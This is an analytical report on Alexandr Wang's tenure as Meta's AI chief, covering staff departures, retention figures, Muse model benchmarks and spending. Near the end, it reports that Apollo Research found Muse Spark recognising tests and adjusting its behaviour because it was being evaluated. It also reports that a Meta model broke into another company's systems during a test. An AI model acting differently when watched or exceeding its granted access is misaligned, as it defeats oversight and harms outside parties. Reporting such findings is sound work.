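Wang brought some of his staff from Scale AI to Meta in 2025. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) describe the Scale AI deal as a way to get both Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team. Meta was paying very well, but these people had also worked for Wang before and were willing to do so again.

Wang could still attract prominent researchers a year later. Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, joined Meta in late August 2026 and reports directly to Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI in January 2026, so The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back* counts Meta as his third leading lab in eight months.

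Metz's arrival is some of the best evidence against the idea that Wang deters researchers. Metz had other options, knew who his boss would be, and could have asked Tulloch, his former co-founder, what the job was like. But Tulloch announced his exit about two weeks after Metz arrived. Given Metz's recent record, his decision to join Meta is also little indication of how long he will stay.

Meta also hired people from laboratories in trouble. The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models left Elon Musk's xAI after SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and that Meta hired some of them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 21 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Meta. Only Anthropic took more, with 25 per cent, while OpenAI took 14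 per cent. Some of these hires may have joined parts of Meta that Wang doesn't run, but his division was the obvious place for people with their skills.

The staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that works on the security of AI systems, joined Meta in June 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Meta made Dawn Song its vice president of AI research the same month, a title Russ Salakhutdinov had held before her. Song, a computer-security expert from the University of California, Berkeley, was one of Virtue's founders. Meta let the Virtue employees go four months later. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that the company's spokesperson said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned" and blamed clashing work styles. Song may have left Meta then too, given her connection with Virtue.

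The Virtue episode may fit LeCun's criticism better than any of the resignations, because Meta conceded that it and a group of researchers it had hired could not work together. Someone with long experience of research might have noticed the mismatch before hiring them. But Meta ended the arrangement, so the researchers didn't flee, and Gold doesn't report that the clash was with Wang.

### Counts, retention rates and ratios

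alphaXiv, a website where people discuss research papers, has counted more than 200 researchers lost by Meta. That sounds like a lot, but it means little without the number who could have left. If they came from a group of 1,000, Meta lost a fifth of its researchers. If they came from a group of 4,000, it lost a twentieth.

A count of departures can be misleading when labs differ in size. In an invented example, Lab A starts the year with 1,000 researchers and loses 100, while Lab B starts with 100 and loses 30. Lab A has more than three times as many departures, but it keeps 90 per cent of its researchers, while Lab B keeps only 70 per cent. The retention rate, the share of people employed at one date who are still there a set time later, is a better measure of how well a lab keeps its staff.

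Retention rates also miss people who join and leave within the period measured. Suppose Lab B also hires 50 people in March and 20 of them leave by December. It now has 50 exits, but its retention rate from January to December is still 70 per cent, because the newcomers weren't there in January. Several of Meta's best-known losses would be missed in this way. The compute lead who came in April 2026 and left in June, for example, would not appear in a retention rate for that calendar year.

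The venture capital firm SignalFire published the most widely quoted retention figures for the leading labs in May 2025, using a database of more than 650 million people's careers (SignalFire, 2025). Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains the measure as the share of people, hired at least two years earlier, who were still there at the end of their second year. It was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 at DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. If the same share stayed each year, Meta was losing about a fifth of its new hires a year (0.8² = 0.64) and Anthropic about a tenth.

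This puts Meta last of the four, but Wang can't be the cause, because SignalFire published the figures the month before Meta hired him. The Meta figure also covers the whole company, including advertising sales staff. In August 2025 Semafor reported a much better result for Meta from the same firm, with two engineers joining for each one who left over the previous year (*Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows*, 2025). Both results can be true, since a company that hires fast can replace people without keeping them any longer.

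SignalFire's latest edition (2026), published in June, can't be used to measure Wang's effect on retention because it compares the labs by the kinds of staff they employ, not by how long people stay. It also leaves out Meta's AI groups because LinkedIn doesn't list them separately from the rest of the company. It does give an attrition rate of about 9 per cent for engineers. If alphaXiv's 200 researchers all left within one year, Meta's losses would exceed that rate only if its research groups had fewer than about 2,200 people.

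Nolan reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki uses public information, leaves out managers and executives, and may miss some people. For each lab, it divides arrivals by departures.

| Lab | Hires still there after two years (published May 2025) | Arrivals per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
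| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) |

Arrivals per departure mostly reward fast growth. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* of its original number leaves, the ratio of arrivals to departures is

1 + *g*/*d*

If 10 per cent of staff leave each year, a lab growing by 20 per cent a year has a ratio of hires to departures of 3, like Meta's, and one growing by 210 per cent has a ratio of 22, like Anthropic's. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022, which would give a ratio of about 16 at the same departure rate. Growth could therefore explain most of the gap between Meta and Anthropic, though SignalFire's figures suggest that Anthropic also keeps people longer.

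Meta gained many more such people than it lost in 2025, according to Zeki's ratio. The ratio covers about five months before Wang arrived as well as the recruiting spree afterwards, and it is too early to include Pang, Yu or Tulloch.

### Rival labs and the reasons for leaving

LeCun called xAI a failure in June 2026, partly because it had lost its founders. He also told CNBC that Musk now found it very hard to hire leading researchers because of how he had treated the earlier team (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He was largely right about the founders. The Information reports that all of xAI's co-founders except Musk have left, along with at least 50 researchers and engineers who were laid off, were fired or resigned.

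Meta has lost people too, but it hasn't had the trouble hiring that LeCun sees at xAI. It recruited Metz, many of the people who left DeepMind and some who left xAI. If researchers thought badly of Wang, hiring should have suffered before retention, because people with several offers can avoid a boss without having to resign. Meta may be paying extra to make up for a poor reputation, and the counter-offers of 2026 suggest that keeping people had become expensive. But it was already making extraordinary offers in the summer of 2025, when Wang had barely started.

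Much of the movement has nothing to do with particular bosses. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers who want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, and others who fear that AI will soon do much of their work and want to earn while they can. These researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical ideas. Meta has been public since 2012, so it can't offer shares in a company that has yet to go public. That alone would draw people to OpenAI and Anthropic, where several of the best-known people who left Meta went.

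Anthropic was already winning people from its rivals before Wang joined Meta. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. Axios counts four co-founders who left Thinking Machines within a year, including Lilian Weng, who said that being a co-founder was harming her health. Meta hired away one of the four, Tulloch.

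DeepMind is the most telling comparison, because Demis Hassabis has the research record that Wang lacks. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left DeepMind for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini models, left for OpenAI. In August Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found a start-up. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, the protein-structure system behind that Nobel Prize, have now left. Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures at DeepMind fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and Hassabis was in charge for nearly all of that time.

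DeepMind retained people better than Meta in SignalFire's 2025 figures, and because it started with so many famous researchers, it had more of them to lose. But critics who blame Meta's departures on Wang's lack of research experience have to explain why DeepMind also lost researchers under Hassabis, who has that experience.

The reasons people gave for leaving DeepMind also support LeCun's case. Current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, falling morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Some researchers also felt work on Gemini was displacing the open-ended science they had joined to do. DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said DeepMind's staff losses grew at the same time.

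Much the same happened at FAIR, where Meta added a publishing review and wanted research that would help its products. LeCun is probably right that restrictions on publishing and pressure for short-term results drive some researchers out. But that can happen under a Nobel laureate as well as under Wang, and the pressure at Meta came from Zuckerberg's decision to catch up on language models, which he made before hiring Wang.

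## What Meta released under Wang, and Wang's standing, April to December 2026

Meta's models are another way to judge Wang's leadership, besides who stayed and who left. The company's best model rose from fourth place on a leading independent ranking in April 2026 to a tie for second in October, two points behind Anthropic's best. This is evidence against the view that the head of a lab must have done research, because if that were true, Meta should have struggled to build good models under Wang.

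### Muse Spark and its updates

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, about nine months after Wang took over. The model takes in images as well as text, and reasons in steps before it answers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives it 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test Wang helped create, and 38 per cent on FrontierScience Research. Both scores come from "Contemplating mode", in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. Meta admitted that Muse Spark was weaker at programming and at long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone.

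*Muse Spark* (2026), published the same day by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the model 52 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18, but the jump overstates the progress of Wang's team a little, because Muse Spark reasoned before answering and Maverick didn't. On a test of realistic office work, Muse Spark scored 1427 against GPT-5.4's 1676. If that scale works like LMArena's, GPT-5.4 would win about four comparisons in five. The Decoder thought Meta had caught up on paper, but pointed out that Anthropic had already set a higher standard with a newer model, Mythos.

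Meta released three updates over the next five months. Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, was better at programming and was the first model Meta sold to developers through a paid interface. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta claimed the update beat Google's latest Gemini but did not compare it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) made that comparison, scoring the update at 51, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.

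Its main attraction was its price of $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which Anthropic and OpenAI can't do to the same extent.

Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, mainly improved on office tasks. It scored 54, against 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5, and tied Meta with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for third place among American labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). On 2 September, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced that "Meta reaches the frontier". The version on general sale scored 61, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, and no model scoring 59 or more cost less per task. These results support Wang's claim to Axios that the model was "very competitive with frontier models" (Axios'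 *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)).

### The Muse agent, Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an app with a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. Witman reports that it quickly became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store, with more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. But Meta can promote an app to the billions of people who already use its products, so the downloads are weak evidence of the quality of the lab's research.

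Muse Wonder followed on 12 October and was the first model from Wang's lab that Meta called frontier-class. It came in two versions, Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes their gains to larger base models, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. The announcement emphasises "Active Memory", which keeps track of what matters to a user across conversations, and "Active Focus", which keeps the model trying other approaches when it gets stuck.

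In *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, Chen (2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI models, similarly placed the new models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and close to the best from OpenAI and Google.

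| Meta model | Index score at release | Best rival at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (August) | 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (September) | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full (October) | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |

Muse Wonder Full has a lower score than Muse Spark 1.3 but is not a weaker model. Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones, so the same model's score falls over time. Maverick scored 49 on the index in April 2025 and 18 on the version in use a year later. Raschka (2026), who keeps a catalogue of model designs, warns that a difference between two versions' scores may come from the tests as much as from the models. Even the score gaps in the table are only roughly comparable, since a point on a harder version can mean a larger difference in ability.

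Progress is easier to measure when all the models are scored on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis at one point listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 34, Muse Spark 1.2 at 40, Muse Spark 1.3 at up to 48 and the ordinary Muse Wonder at 52. Meta's models had therefore improved since July, and by a large amount for three months.

Muse Wonder was also expensive to use. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts its cost at $6.95 per task on the newest version of the index, where it scores 44. Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November, scores 36 at $0.14 per task, matching Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for about a third of the cost. Meta was by then very competitive in cheap models, but the top of the ranking had changed, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on 17 November.

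On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, its first large Muse model with open weights. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5 per cent, for any one token. A computer running it needs enough memory to hold all the parameters but does much less arithmetic than if it used them all for every token. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

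The claim in that title is true, but American competition was weak. On the same day, Artificial Analysis had named an Nvidia model with 26 points as the leading American open model. The best open models were Chinese, and Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both released by August. Eight days later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place among all models, open or closed.

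Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. Because it came out after Muse Spark 1.3 and was weaker, some observers suspected that extra safety training had damaged it. Lambert thought it more likely that the model was a version of 1.2 that had lost about one point to that training. Meta had released a two-month-old model and kept its best ones closed. The licence requires products to display "Built with Muse", and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. LeCun had argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 openly, and Muse Spark Open was only a partial return to that policy.

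### Matching Maverick with a tenth of the compute

When Meta announced Muse Spark, it wrote that its rebuilt pre-training process could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", meaning fewer than a tenth as many arithmetic operations. Meta trained a series of small models with the new process and fitted a scaling law, a formula for how performance improves as compute grows. It then compared how much compute the old and new processes need to reach the same performance.

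A simple scaling law has the form

L = A · C<sup>−0.05</sup>

where L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, C is the compute, and A depends on the training process. The exponent here is only an illustration. Suppose a new process lowers A by 11 per cent. It can then reach the old error with 0.89<sup>20</sup> of the old compute, which is about a tenth. A tenfold saving can therefore come from a fairly modest improvement in error, because adding compute reduces the error so slowly.

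The claim is about the efficiency of the training process, not the total compute used. Meta may have used as much compute on Muse Spark as on Maverick, or more, and got a better model as a result. VentureBeat wrongly attributed the saving to "thought compression", a technique from a later stage of training that is unrelated to the comparison with Maverick. In thought compression, Meta rewards correct answers but penalises long reasoning, so the finished model solves problems with fewer tokens and is cheaper to run.

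Meta's figure is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it without the small models and their training records. Maverick was also easy to beat, because it was a disappointing model and a year old. Meta had since hired people from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and part of the saving probably came from learning what those labs already knew. Meta also says Muse Spark was more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". Its main rivals don't publish their base models, so the comparison probably excluded those models.

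### Whether to believe the scores

Meta had advertised a leaderboard score for Llama 4 that came from a model it didn't release, so outsiders had good reason to test Muse themselves. Artificial Analysis tested each of the first three Muse Spark versions, using early access from Meta. Hardly anyone could repeat the tests in April, because Meta offered developers only a private preview. From July, developers in the United States could apply to use the model through the paid interface and run their own tests.

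Independent results mostly agreed with Meta's description of its models. In April, Artificial Analysis found Muse Spark strong on images and science and weak as an agent, much as Meta had said. It scored the model at 39.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, far below the 58 per cent Meta reported, but it tested the ordinary mode, not Contemplating mode, so both figures can be right. Muse Spark 1.1 also did well with human voters, coming sixth on Text Arena, which works like LMArena. It was 15 points behind Claude Fable 5, and on such a scale that gap means voters would have preferred Fable 5 only about 52 per cent of the time.

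Some of the good results deserve less weight. Muse Spark 1.1 led MCP Atlas, which tests how well models use software tools over several steps, with 88.1 per cent against 83.3 for Claude Fable 5. Scale AI runs that test. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang kept a seat on Scale's board when he moved to Meta. There is no sign that Scale favoured Meta, but a ranking by an unconnected company is better evidence.

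Meta's highest scores also came from versions that few people could use at first. In September a version of Muse Spark 1.3 that reasons for longer scored 62, but only Meta's partners could use it. Muse Wonder Full was open only to subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool. The ordinary Muse Wonder, which developers can build into their own products, was probably about six points behind Opus 5.5, not two. The published results made clear which version had earned which score, so this resembles the Maverick affair less than it might seem.

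Meta's score on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge rose from 4 to 18 to 22 over the first three Muse Spark models, while the share of questions they answered correctly fell from 45 per cent to 41 and then 38. The test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals to answer. The score rose because the models declined more questions and gave fewer wrong answers, which is useful in an assistant but is not an increase in factual knowledge.

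The most common suspicion about any lab's scores is "benchmaxxing", or training a model for popular tests at the expense of everything else. When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it addressed this suspicion by plotting each model's score on the kinds of task Meta had trained it for against its score on other kinds. Meta found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than would be expected from Muse Spark 1.3's results. Meta chose both sets of tasks, so the comparison alone is weak evidence against benchmaxxing.

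But the change to the Intelligence Index in November provides a rough outside check on Meta's claim that Muse Wonder's ability is broader. The new version has nine tests, covering office work, programming, science and general ability in equal parts. In Artificial Analysis' listing for early December, Muse Spark 1.3 has 37 points, down 23 per cent from 48 on the older version. The ordinary Muse Wonder fell 15 per cent, from 52 to 44. Its smaller drop supports Meta's claim but doesn't settle it, because harder tests may also lower weaker models' scores more.

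Safety tests are harder to trust because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined a nearly finished Muse Spark and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen. The model often recognised a scenario as a trap and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta found early evidence that this awareness affected the model's behaviour on a small number of tests, decided that it was no reason to delay the release, and published the finding.

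### The cost

Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. Witman reports that investors reacted nervously to each increase. This spending covers the whole company, including the data centres behind its advertising, but the AI models are the main reason it has grown so much.

Zuckerberg and Wang both remember being nervous about it. On the podcast in October, Zuckerberg recalled discussing a cheque of "$100 billion or $200 billion" late in 2025 and asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. Wang said Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii at the end of that year. He recalled her saying that "this model has to work" and that a failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

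They told these stories in the week Muse Wonder came out, when they could laugh about them. The stories still show how much money Meta had staked on a lab that had not yet released a language model, and that Zuckerberg made the final decision. Few heads of research have had such a budget, so Wang's results are hard to compare with those of a lab that had to choose its experiments more carefully.

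### Wang's standing

By autumn, the March rumour that Zuckerberg had sidelined Wang had mostly faded. Wang appeared on stage at Meta's Connect conference in September, and Zuckerberg said on the podcast that he had been quietly impressed by Wang for years. In October, the Financial Times said in a profile of Wang that his early models had lagged behind rivals', but that people now talked of him as a possible successor to Zuckerberg.

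Talk of succession is weak evidence of how well someone runs a research lab, and Zuckerberg, who is 42 and controls Meta through his voting shares, has announced no plan to leave. The talk suggests that people had begun to see Wang as a leader of the company and not only of its AI work, and running a company was the skill he had offered from the start.

Wang was still chief AI officer in late November. On 22 November, after an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He added that he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done.

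That record is mixed. During a test earlier in the year, a Meta model broke into another company's systems after a contractor had given it internet access. Wang told Axios in September that Meta, unlike other leading labs, had not had to pause any work over safety, but had greatly increased its safety spending. Wang expects superintelligence soon, and he now disagrees with LeCun more openly than in January, when LeCun could only guess at Wang's opinion.

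### How much of the credit is Wang's

Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes Wang's appointment as a bet that an outsider's urgency could succeed where Meta's established AI organisation had struggled. The models have improved enough to make the bet look reasonable. But when Meta appointed Wang in 2025, it also hired dozens of leading researchers and began to spend far more on computing power, so it's impossible to tell from the models alone which change mattered most.

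Zuckerberg's support was necessary for Muse but clearly not enough by itself. He provided the money and recruited many of the researchers himself, and the lab would not have existed without him. But he was also in charge, and Meta was already spending heavily, when Llama 4 disappointed.

Computing power probably explains much of the step from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder, since Meta attributes it to larger base models. It explains less of Meta's recovery as a whole. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that four labs had come within single digits of the leader since early June: Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. The Chinese companies did so even though they find it harder to get advanced chips. Meta's achievement is also less remarkable because good methods were evidently spreading and several labs were catching up under very different leaders.

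The researchers deserve most of the credit for the models themselves. Shengjia Zhao set the scientific direction, and people who had built models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did work that Wang could not have done. Meta's older teams also contributed. Muse Spark reused some of Llama 4's code and data, and Meta credited "teams across Meta" when it launched Muse Wonder.

Wang's own contribution was helping to recruit these people, prioritizing better models over quick products, and keeping a new lab productive. The lab released four versions of Muse Spark in five months and a stronger model six weeks later. A bad manager could easily have wasted the same people and money, as the quarrels of the lab's first summer suggested. Wang probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for the lab's speed and a small share for its science.

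By releasing good models, Wang has answered one version of LeCun's criticism, that a person with no research experience can't run a lab that builds competitive LLMs. He has now run one for more than a year, with an experienced scientist beside him. Wang says LeCun congratulated the lab on Muse Spark. But catching up is easier than leading, because rivals have already shown what works and Meta could hire people who knew how to do it. Choosing a direction when nobody knows what will work depends more on research judgement, and Meta has not yet had to do that.

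LeCun's remark was about whether Wang knows what attracts and repels researchers. A lab can build good models while its researchers are unhappy, if it pays them enough and they want to see the work finished. Models also reflect who worked at the lab while they were being developed. Ruoming Pang, Jiahui Yu and Andrew Tulloch all worked in Wang's division during the development of the Muse models, and all three had left or announced that they were leaving before Muse Wonder came out. If losing them hurts Meta, the effect will show in its 2027 models.
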